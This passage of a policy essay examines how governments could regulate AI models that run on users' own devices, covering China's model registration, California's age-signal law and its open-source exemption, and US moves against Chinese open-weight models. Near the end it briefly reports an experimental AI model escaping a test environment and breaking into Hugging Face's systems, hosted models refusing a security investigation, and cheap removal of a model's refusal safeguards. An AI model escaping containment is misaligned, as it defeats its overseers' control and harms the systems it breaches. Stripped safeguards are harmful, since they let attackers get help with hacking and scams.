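MiniCPM, a family of small models that the Beijing company ModelBest makes for use on devices, is connected even more closely to the phone list. On the day the CAC published the list, Samsung and ModelBest announced that several of Samsung's flagship phones would include MiniCPM models, according to the law firm 植德律师事务所. Anyone can also download MiniCPM models from public sites, and people had done so more than 38 million times. The smallest recent one has 1 billion parameters, so at 4 bits per parameter it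 takes up half a gigabyte and runs on practically any computer. It isn't clear whether Samsung registered exactly this model, but a user can get a very similar one without the phone and its filter.

A downloaded Chinese model still avoids some subjects, even when it runs offline, because its developers trained it to avoid them. But the owner can retrain it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. Anyone in China who obtained that version could use it at home without going through a phone maker or app store.

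Chinese rules mostly don't apply to private use of AI models. The interim measures cover services for the public, and Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. It doesn't mention individuals, but somebody who runs a model for their own purposes isn't offering a service to anyone. A bank could run Qwen on its own computers for its staff without registering. Somebody who builds a chatbot or an app on the model has to register when they open it to the public.

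The state treats a private copy of a model roughly as it treats a word processor, and other laws still apply to what people do with the output. A person who uses a local model to write scam messages or banned political leaflets can be punished for the scam or the leaflets if the police find out.

It is less clear whether publishing a weights file counts as offering a service. Chinese developers generally publish their weights and register the chatbots they run. The clean-up campaign removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules, a tiny number compared with the 14,000 other products. The government evidently can act against Chinese hosting sites but has so far chosen to concentrate on services with many users.

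This is a reasonable choice for a government that wants to control public opinion. A few thousand people with unfiltered models on their laptops can't easily spread what they generate, because social media companies also censor posts, whether a person or an AI wrote them. It would be a much worse choice for a government that feared a single dangerous user, who could do harm without publishing anything.

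### Limits on exporting weights

Chinese officials have reportedly also considered restricting the export of weights. They could do so through an existing catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. In 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. If it added the weights of advanced models, a company such as Moonshot would presumably need a licence to put them on a public site, since people abroad could download them.

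Such a rule would be easy to enforce on new models, because only a few Chinese companies train models of that quality and all of them depend on the government's goodwill. A weaker rule that let companies publish weights only on Chinese sites for Chinese users would probably fail, because one user could copy the file abroad.

The Chinese government also has reasons to let companies keep releasing model weights. On 31 July 2026, four days after Moonshot released the files of Kimi K3, a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for their open models and said Chinese models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide. The spokesman also promised to speed up work on a general AI law that would balance development and security, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese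 state research centre. That law could settle the status of open weights, but the government seems unlikely to want to stop downloads that its spokesman presented as an achievement. Meanwhile, some American politicians are trying to keep the same models out of the United States.

An export limit would be aimed at foreigners, so people in China could still download the models from domestic sites and run them unsupervised unless the government also restricted publication at home.

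## California's age signal and the exemption for open-source systems

China's regulator deals with seven phone brands and mostly leaves personal computers alone. California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) went further in one respect by placing a duty on the maker of every operating system, on computers as well as phones. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law concerns children's ages, not AI models, so it is only a precedent. But a rule that made devices report or ration AI use would probably have to work through operating systems too, and California has already exempted open-source systems from its law.

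### What the law requires

An operating-system provider, under the law, is anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls the operating system software" on a computer, phone or other general-purpose device. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the law in its amended form, which works like this:

1. When somebody sets up an account on a new device, the operating system asks for the age or birth date of its main user. A parent answers for a child.
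2. The system turns the answer into one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and 18 or over.
3. When the user downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store. This message is called the signal.
4. The developer must treat the signal as the main evidence of the user's age, unless it has clear and convincing information of its own that the age is different.

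The law treats a developer that receives a signal as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignored the signal. This matters because other laws impose duties on companies that know a user is a child. By July 2027, operating-system providers must also let people enter an age on devices they already own.

The penalty is up to $2,500 per affected child for each negligent violation and $7,500 for each intentional one. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and a company that makes a good-faith effort isn't liable for a wrong signal.

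An AI app from Apple's or Google's store would have to request the age signal like any other app, even if its model ran entirely on the phone. The law has little other effect on on-device models.

The operating system accepts whatever age the account holder types. The law doesn't require an identity document, a face scan or hardware attestation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Age verification signals* (2026) observes that simply asking for a birth date "provides no real verification", although it presents AB 1043 as a better approach. The law has the question asked during setup, when a parent is more likely to be present, but a teenager who sets up a laptop alone can still lie.

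That weakness probably helped the law to pass. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* reports that by October 2025 Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed stricter laws, which required app stores to verify ages and block children's downloads that lacked parental approval. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* describes California's law as a compromise that reportedly won over big technology companies that had opposed the Utah and Texas versions. Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores* lists Google, OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Pinterest among the California law's backers. No legislator in either chamber voted against it.

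### A system without an owner

Few people seem to have asked whether the law applied to Linux until after the governor had signed it. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted in March that the technology press had only recently started asking what "operating system" meant. The definition had no exceptions, so on a plain reading it included every Linux distribution (a version of Linux that a group packages and publishes). The law also carelessly defined a "user" as a child, so strictly speaking no user could be in the adult bracket.

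Tom's Hardware's *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems* explains why the law would be hard to enforce against Linux. Distributions such as Debian and Arch have no central account system. People download them from mirrors (copies of the download site) worldwide, and anyone can change the code. The groups behind small distributions have no legal teams and could not easily afford to build the signal. The article predicted that those who didn't comply would add a notice that their software wasn't intended for use in California.

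The fines would have been enormous for a volunteer project. If a distribution had 1,000 child users in California, a single negligent failure towards each of them could cost:

1,000 × $2,500 = $2.5 million

Penalties would be hard to collect from volunteers who were scattered across several countries and earned nothing from the software. California wasn't preparing for that kind of effort. Legislative analysts expected enforcement to cost the state's justice department at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, roughly the cost of one or two lawyers.

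Even a successful lawsuit might change little. Windows Central's *I knew Linux PCs would get a free pass* quotes a Linux user who said that if the distribution Linux Mint added an age check, nobody would have a reason to choose that version. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, said it would not comply, and that if regulations prevented the sale of devices in some region, "so be it". China can make Apple comply by threatening its phone sales, but the same threat would not work on a project that would rather lose sales than comply.

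According to EFF, open-source developers called the law an existential threat, and EFF argued that the burden fell disproportionately on them. EFF also considers any compulsory age check a threat to free speech and anonymity. It expects fear of liability to push companies towards checking identity documents, even though the law doesn't require that. ID Tech Wire's *California exempts open-source operating systems from age-signal duty* (2026) identifies the practical difficulty that device-level age signals assume "an identifiable operator who can be held accountable".

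### How the exemption passed

The amending bill, AB 1856, came from Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who had written the original law. Newsom had asked for changes when he signed it, but on behalf of streaming services and game developers, whose customers often share family accounts. The Linux problem joined the list later. CalMatters (2026) has collected the bill's versions, analyses and votes, which give this sequence:

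| Date in 2026 | What happened | Open-source systems | Browsers and websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Wicks introduces the bill, with no changes of substance | Subject to the law | Outside it |
| April | The Assembly adds duties for browsers, and for websites that other laws require to check ages | Subject to the law | Subject to it |
| 18 May | A new version adds the open-source exemption | Exempt | Subject to it |
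| 26 May | The Assembly passes the bill, 68–1 | Exempt | Subject to it |
| 1 July | The Senate removes the duties on browsers and websites | Exempt | Outside it |
| 26 and 27 August | The Senate passes the bill, 39–0, and the Assembly accepts the changes, 69–0 | Exempt | Outside it |
| 10 September | Newsom signs the bill | Exempt | Outside it |

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, made a strong case for including browsers. It argued that children move freely between apps and websites, so if browsers were excluded, a platform could avoid its duties whenever a child used the browser instead of the app.

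Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, replied that the original law had worked as policy partly because app stores are centralised, so the operating system can reliably stand between the user and the app. The web has no such central place. TechNet, another industry group, made much the same point. Both groups represent companies that would have had to do the extra work, but they were right about this difference, and the final law again applies to operating systems, app stores and app developers. It keeps one extension to the web, under which a developer that receives a signal also counts as knowing the user's age on its own website if the user has an account there.

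Alajaji (2026) withdrew EFF's opposition to the bill on 15 July in *A.B. 1856*, a letter on the group's behalf. She did so because the bill no longer included the browser and website duties and kept the open-source exemption, but she maintained that the underlying law threatened privacy and was probably unconstitutional. Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Motion Picture Association still opposed the bill in late August, but no legislator voted against it.

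### Who is exempt

The exemption is one sentence in the definition of an operating-system provider. It excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app "under license terms that permit a recipient to copy, redistribute, and modify the software". Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law* concludes that the common open-source licences meet this test. Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and GrapheneOS are therefore exempt, while the law still covers Windows, macOS, iOS and ordinary Android. The amended law also applies only to operating systems with an account setup feature, so a system without accounts would be exempt whatever its licence.

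The best-known unsettled case is SteamOS, an operating system for gaming devices made by Valve, which runs the Steam game store. Valve builds it on Arch Linux, which is open source, but TechSpot points out that Valve publishes its own official copies and includes the proprietary Steam program. A recipient can copy and change most of the system but not all of it, and the exemption doesn't specify how much is enough. EFF had written more generally in May that the law was unclear about open-source systems inside commercial products.

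Valve is also a provider that could comply. It has staff, customer accounts and a shop, and California could fine it. If SteamOS turns out to be exempt, it will be because of how its components are licensed, even though the original complaint was that volunteers could not do the work of complying.

Bigger companies might try the same argument. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) notes that the exemption applies to the person or entity and mentions an operating system "or application". Microsoft distributes several programs under open licences, so on the most literal reading it would no longer count as an operating-system provider, even for Windows. A court would probably reject this reading because it would exempt most of the companies the law was written for. At the start of September, neither a court nor the attorney general had settled the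 point, and EFF had also suggested that legislators clarify the sentence.

A draft that Windows Central quoted in May exempted only distributors that placed no technical or contractual restrictions on installing modified versions, so a company that put open-source software on a locked device would not have qualified. The enacted version has no such condition.

### A reporting duty for AI models

If a legislature copied this law for AI, it might require every operating system to record which models ran on it, or how much text they produced, and report that to an authority. Microsoft, Apple and Google could comply. Debian's volunteers would object, as they did to the age signal, that they have no accounts, no servers to receive reports and no control over what people do with the code. If the legislature then responded as California did, it would exempt the systems on which a user-installed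 model is hardest to supervise. Downloaded models also run well on Windows and Macs, but the owner of a Linux computer can read, change and replace every part of the system that might do the reporting.

The duty would be harder to defend than the age signal. A parent might welcome a Linux distribution with an age setting, and some volunteers might add one without any law, but almost nobody would want a version that reported their use of AI. The age signal is also a single fact, which the user supplies and the operating system passes to apps. The law forbids providers to share it for other purposes, and forbids anyone to request it unless a law requires them to. Reports on AI use would be continuous, describe what people do and go to the state.

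Telemetry requirements might also be harder to defend in court. Opponents had challenged two earlier California laws on children's use of the internet, and both the legislature's analysts and Wicks described AB 1043 as an attempt to avoid such challenges with content-neutral rules. A duty to count a model's output might qualify as neutral, but a duty to report dangerous prompts would depend on what people wrote.

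California's definitions would also need rewriting. The amended law defines a developer as someone whose app is in an app store that distributes other companies' software, so it doesn't seem to cover a program offered only on its maker's website, even on Windows. A file of weights probably isn't an "application", because the user can't run it without another program.

This exemption is a limited precedent for AI models. California's legislators gave up very little by granting it, since few children use Linux and the law could meet most of its aims without covering it. Legislators who believed that a local model could help somebody build a weapon would have a much stronger reason to refuse an exemption, but they would face the enforcement problem that California avoided. They could fine the companies that sell computers with Linux already installed, since those companies are easy to find,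 but a buyer could still replace the operating system at home.

### When partial coverage is enough

Most people never replace the operating system that came with their device, so exempting open-source systems may not weaken a law about children very much. If nearly all families use Windows, macOS, iOS or Android, an age signal on those systems can help nearly all of them, even if a few teenagers install Linux. The signal already has a much larger gap, since any child can type a false birth date.

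Some rules for on-device AI have similar aims. A legislature might want children's devices to use a model with stricter filters, or might want rough statistics on how many people use local models and for how long. Duties on the main commercial systems could achieve most of this, especially for vendor-controlled models, and exempting open-source systems would do little to undermine these aims.

The exemption matters more when the rule is meant to catch people who want to avoid it. If 95% of computers run commercial systems and 1,000 people plan to use a local model for fraud, the rule applies to 950 of them, assuming they choose their systems as everyone else does. But Linux is free, and many distributions can run from a memory stick without replacing the system already on the computer. If half of the 950 switch, the rule applies to only 475, who are probably the least careful. The authorities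 might still be glad to catch them. But when one competent person is enough to cause the harm, what matters is how many people can switch, and practically anyone who can install and run a downloaded model can also install Linux.

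## American attempts to restrict Chinese open-weight models

California's legislators could exempt open-source systems because the companies they cared about most remained subject to the law. Federal officials who worry about Chinese AI don't have that option, because they are concerned about files that anyone may copy and change. Since 2025 they have considered several ways to restrict Chinese open-weight models, including a trade blacklist and liability for American hosts. By early December 2026 they had removed only DeepSeek's products from the government's own systems and contracts, and had not restricted private users.

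American businesses have meanwhile adopted the models widely. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose. Chinese models also made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a congressional investigation.

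### Four plans that officials dropped

The first restrictions came soon after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes early action by the governments of Texas, New York and Virginia, and bills in Georgia and Kansas to keep Chinese AI models off state devices. One state's executive order also barred anyone from using DeepSeek's AI on the state's wireless networks. In June 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban Chinese AI systems from the federal government (The Independent, *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies*, 2025). All these measures apply to governments' own equipment, networks or purchases.

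Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, citing unnamed sources, describes four broader measures that the Trump administration was privately considering.

| Measure considered in 2025 | How it would have worked | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | The Commerce Department would add several Chinese AI developers to its trade blacklist | No general move against the leading developers, though Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, was already on the list |
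| Security advisory | The National Security Agency (NSA) and a White House cybersecurity office would warn companies about Chinese AI labs | Three agencies issued an advisory in September 2026, mainly about the copying of American models |
| Liability for hosts | American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches | Not adopted |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce would use its powers over foreign technology in American supply chains | Not adopted for AI models |

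Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. One of Axios' sources also said that leading AI labs or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source didn't name the labs, so the claim is hard to check, but many technology companies suspected the same.

By the summer of 2026, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had opposed restrictions, had left, and officials concerned with national security had gained influence in the administration. Chinese developers had also improved their models, which made the security argument for restrictions more persuasive.

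### The reaction to Kimi K3

Four days after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios reported that parts of the administration were reviving the idea of a ban. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had distilled American models without permission, using their outputs to train K3. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* (Shepard and Eastland) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against companies that did this. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that it seemed certain the administration would put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List.

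Much of the American technology industry objected. The startup investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter on 22 July, citing a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. A larger letter, led by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, followed two days later. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* (2026) gives an early count of 77 signatories, and the copy in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 250.

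The signatories argued that open weights reduce costs, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accepted that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws more easily in an open model. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to help startups and researchers get computing power. Just Security notes that the letter doesn't mention China, although the proposed restrictions were about Chinese models.

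The companies that signed the letter against restrictions include Hugging Face, the leading site for downloading weights; Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computers that companies use to run them; and the makers of Ollama and LM Studio. DoorDash and Coinbase, which use Chinese models, also signed. The government would need cooperation from many of these companies to enforce a ban, and their commercial interest in opposing one gives them more reason to resist it in court.

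OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, had already accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

### Anthropic's denial

On 27 July Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called less capable open models a public good and said a ban would not address the two dangers that worried him most.

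His main worry was that an authoritarian government could use AI for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing the weights and whether or not American companies used Chinese models. His second was that criminals or terrorists could use a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thought open weights were probably riskier here, but he noted that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", so a ban that applied only to American businesses would miss them.

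Amodei instead supported tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, objected that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that made the models good. The objection is partly fair, since chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would both make Chinese models worse, and Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, would face weaker competitors. But neither measure would stop anyone in America from downloading a model that already exists.

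Compulsory testing is closer to a distribution limit, because developers presumably could not publish a model that failed. An American regulator could enforce this against Meta or Nvidia, but Moonshot could publish from Beijing without taking the test. Washington would then have to decide whether to block the file, a decision it has been avoiding. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China, and he thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible.

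### The government's own systems

In August the administration settled on a framework that lets developers of closed models voluntarily submit them for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after release. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Axios that restrictions on Chinese models were a separate "access and procurement fight".

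The government was already restricting its own purchases. On 24 July, the date on Nvidia's letter, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their computers. It did not publish the order until October. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes similar orders from the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence.

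The DHS order also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek. Under common contract clauses, contractors must make a reasonable effort to find such products in their government work and report any within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

Most of the Department of Homeland Security's reasons for ordering federal agencies to remove DeepSeek products concern the company's online service. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* lists data storage in China, the collection of personal details when users open accounts, and weaknesses in the iPhone app. None of these applies to weights that an agency runs on its own computers. The department also said that the models themselves might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, according to The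 Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. That could apply to a local copy, but it is much harder to prove.

### The House committees' report

The House committees on homeland security and on competition with China published a joint report on 20 November after a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Its foreword compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen consider AI models worse in one respect, because users can download a model, alter it, rename it and put it into other products without disclosing its origin.

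The committees studied three companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American providers' computers. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had spent at least $5,000 on computing for each of 25 Chinese model families it had deployed. Anysphere built the main model in Cursor, its programming tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised Kimi.

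IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model in a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch most other uses almost immediately. This somewhat weakens the comparison with Huawei, because replacing a model does not require work on cell towers. Dependence could still become expensive if American alternatives remain poor or Chinese developers charge more. The committees note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

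The report contains 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak, the proposed restrictions would ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The committees also want an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and components inside a product. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) mentions a standard for recording where models come from.

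None of the proposed bans covers a private person's computer, and none covers an ordinary company such as Airbnb unless it works for the government or runs critical infrastructure. The committees didn't establish that any of the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak.

Congress had not enacted any of the recommendations by early December. Both chairmen are Republicans, and Democrats will take control of the House in January, so others will decide whether to pursue the recommendations. Lau and colleagues describe the year-end push on the defence bill as an effort to restrict chips rather than models. Also in November, The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported a plan to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage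 use of the models without a new restriction, but it was unclear whether the plan was gaining support.

Political pressure had some effect even without a law. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which develops its own Grok models, so Cursor also had a business reason to switch.

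### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

In 2025, privacy regulators in three governments acted against the DeepSeek app, which was a narrower restriction. Their actions are a useful comparison because DeepSeek distributed R1 both through an app and as weights.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek in late January 2025 what personal data it collected. A day later, the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, so the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

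DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea in mid-February under an agreement with the country's privacy regulator, although people who already had the app could keep using it. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without proper consent. The app returned to South Korean app stores in late April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy.

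In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent German users' data to China without adequate protection. She made the report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the companies to review it but doesn't automatically force them to remove the app.

None of these regulators acted against the weights. DeepSeek had published R1 under a licence that let anybody copy, change and sell it, and had also published smaller models trained on R1's outputs. Somebody in Rome who could no longer install the app could still download one of the smaller models and run it on an ordinary laptop without sending any data to China.

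| | DeepSeek's app | DeepSeek's downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | DeepSeek's servers | The user's computer |
| Who sees the prompts | DeepSeek | Nobody else, if the software sends nothing out |
| Whom a regulator can order to act | DeepSeek, Apple, Google | Hosting sites, for new downloads |
| Effect of a removal | Fewer new users, and none if the servers shut them out | No effect on existing copies |

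People who switched to the weights solved the problem that had prompted the privacy regulators' investigations. But the switch would be a poor outcome for a government worried about misuse, because it moves people from a service that keeps logs to one that doesn't.

The House committees' foreword mentions breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It isn't clear whether the model ran on the attacker's own computer or on a server. South Korea's app suspension of 2025 wasn't meant to prevent this kind of misuse and had long since ended, but even if it had still been in force, it wouldn't have stopped someone who used the weights.

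### Enforcing a ban

A wider American ban would have to work at several levels, and would be harder to enforce the closer it came to the user.

**Hosting sites.** Hugging Face is an American company and could remove the official pages of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot within hours. Removing altered versions would take longer. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* counts more than 113,000 models on the site built from Qwen alone. Many uploaders state which model they started from, so the site could find those versions with a search. It could also compare unlabelled files with the originals, since retraining often changes the weights only slightly. But that comparison would not identify a model trained from scratch on Qwen's answers, because its weights would be entirely different.

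Removing Chinese models from the catalogues of programs such as Ollama would probably affect casual laptop users most. Determined users would go elsewhere. Alibaba runs its own hosting site, ModelScope, in China, and people also share weights through torrents, which let users download pieces of a file from one another. A Chinese official has claimed 10 billion downloads of the country's models. Many of these were probably automatic repeats, but if one in a million produced a copy that somebody kept and was willing to share, there would be 10,000 sources.

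A ban would work best against cloud companies that run Chinese models for customers, because they advertise the models by name, have offices in the United States and can change their catalogues in a day. The liability order that the administration considered in 2025 would have applied to these companies. Even without a ban, the order would probably have led most of them to stop offering Chinese models. The House committees say ordinary tests may not detect the models' security problems, so no host could honestly guarantee that a Chinese model was safe.

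Restrictions are harder to enforce through companies that rent out computers without choosing the software that runs on them, because these companies know how many chips a customer uses but normally don't inspect the files. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that firms could also host the models through subsidiaries abroad, although cloud companies' identity checks and American export controls would limit this.

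**Corporate users.** Large companies would mostly obey a clear law because they have lawyers, auditors and a lot to lose, but the models' low price gives them a strong reason to keep using them. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek charges $0.87 for a million tokens of output from its V4 Pro model, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, and Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending while using more tokens. A company that runs the weights offline on its own computers also leaves no record with a supplier, so the authorities would depend on audits, whistleblowers, or an outsider who recognises the model, as happened with Cursor.

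It also isn't obvious when an altered model stops being Chinese, such as when an American company retrains Qwen on its own records and then trains a smaller model on the result. The DHS order covers products that third parties developed using DeepSeek. That works for contractors who must answer the government's questions, but they can report only what their suppliers disclose. The government has had trouble with its own systems too. In September, Reuters found an Alibaba model running a search tool on a federal website.

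A person who already has the model file can run it without any of these companies. Removing Chinese models from Hugging Face would make new versions harder to find, but a model that can write a convincing scam email this year will still be able to write one in five years. To reach existing copies, a legislature would have to make possessing them an offence, and the police would need a way to find out who has them.

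### How much use a ban would stop

A ban on hosts and companies could probably stop most American use of Chinese models. Nobody has measured how that use divides between hosts, companies' own servers and personal computers, but a hypothetical division shows the likely pattern. Suppose that for every 100 words Americans generate with Chinese models, 70 come from commercial hosts, 25 from companies' own servers and 5 from personal computers. If a ban stopped 95% of the first, 80% of the second and 10% of the third, the reduction would be:

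(70 × 0.95) + (25 × 0.80) + (5 × 0.10) = 66.5 + 20 + 0.5 = 87

Total use would fall by 87%, but use on personal computers would fall by only 10%. Of every 100 words, 13 would remain, and personal computers would account for 4.5 of them, about a third.

Whether this counts as success depends on the government's purpose. An 87% reduction is a great success if the purpose is to keep American companies from becoming dependent on China, because the people still running Qwen at home hardly matter to that goal. But a ban meant to stop someone from using a model to attack a bank would remove mostly harmless uses and leave the attacker, and criminals abroad would not have to obey it.

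The available figures can't settle the question. Uren notes that OpenRouter's records omit models that people run on private infrastructure, and that the committees think spending data could "drastically understate" how common Chinese models are. The records would also be a poor measure of a ban's success, because users could leave OpenRouter and run the same models on their own machines, which would lower recorded use but not total use.

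A ban would also take tools away from defenders. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* describes a 2026 case in which an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to investigate, but the hosted models blocked the work, so the staff ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own computers.

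This is a strong example, since an investigator has to examine malicious code and a cautious filter can't always distinguish that from writing it. But it is one case, and closed developers could fix part of the problem by giving verified security staff fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. A model's willingness to help also benefits attackers. CNAS (2026) reports that in tests by CAISI, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Developers' safeguards may not help much, since according to the committees, cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% cost about $4,400.

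Amodei doubts that wide access generally favours defenders. He argues that in biology an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus from common materials, while vaccines and treatments take years to develop. The letter's signatories mostly had cybersecurity in mind, where defenders can sometimes repair a flaw in hours. Both could be right about their own examples, which would be a reason to judge models by their abilities rather than by country of origin.

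The committees' main alternative to restrictions is a national programme to build better American open-weight models, with public computing power and government contracts. Uren considers this the best of their ideas. The highest-ranked American open model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Better American models would give companies a reason to switch voluntarily. The programme would do nothing about misuse, however, because an American model on someone's laptop is as hard to supervise as a Chinese one.

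### What the law allows

Export law gives the government little power over published weights, because the Commerce Department's rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control but exempted models with published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic concerned models whose weights the company had kept private.

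The Entity List is also poorly suited to stopping downloads, because it mainly restricts what people send to a listed company, not what they receive from it. Zhipu's weights are still public although it is on the list, and Coinbase's chief executive has said openly that Coinbase uses Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Axios' source expected that listing Chinese labs would effectively cut off American access. A listing could still deter cautious companies, especially those that want to send the developer code or technical information.

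Commerce's supply-chain powers are better suited to the purpose because they cover foreign technology coming into the country. In 2024 the department used them to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans or updating it. People who kept using copies they already had faced no penalty. The ban still put pressure on them because antivirus software becomes much less useful without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working as well as before.

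Those powers rest on a 1977 emergency law, which is also the basis for most sanctions. Congress later amended it to bar presidents from regulating imports of "informational materials" such as books, films and recordings under the law. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A user of Chinese models could argue that a file of weights is also information. The government would reply that people run weights like software rather than read them.

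The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes Huizenga's April 2026 bill, which would identify companies guilty of improper distillation and prompt the government to consider blacklisting or sanctioning them. Punishing particular conduct would have a firmer justification than a ban based on nationality. But sanctions would mostly affect a company's payments and business partners, and Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid the Chinese developers nor signed agreements with them.

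Congress could pass a new law, but the First Amendment's protection of speech might limit it, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. The closest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court reasoned that the government could regulate what the program did, even though its code was also a form of expression.

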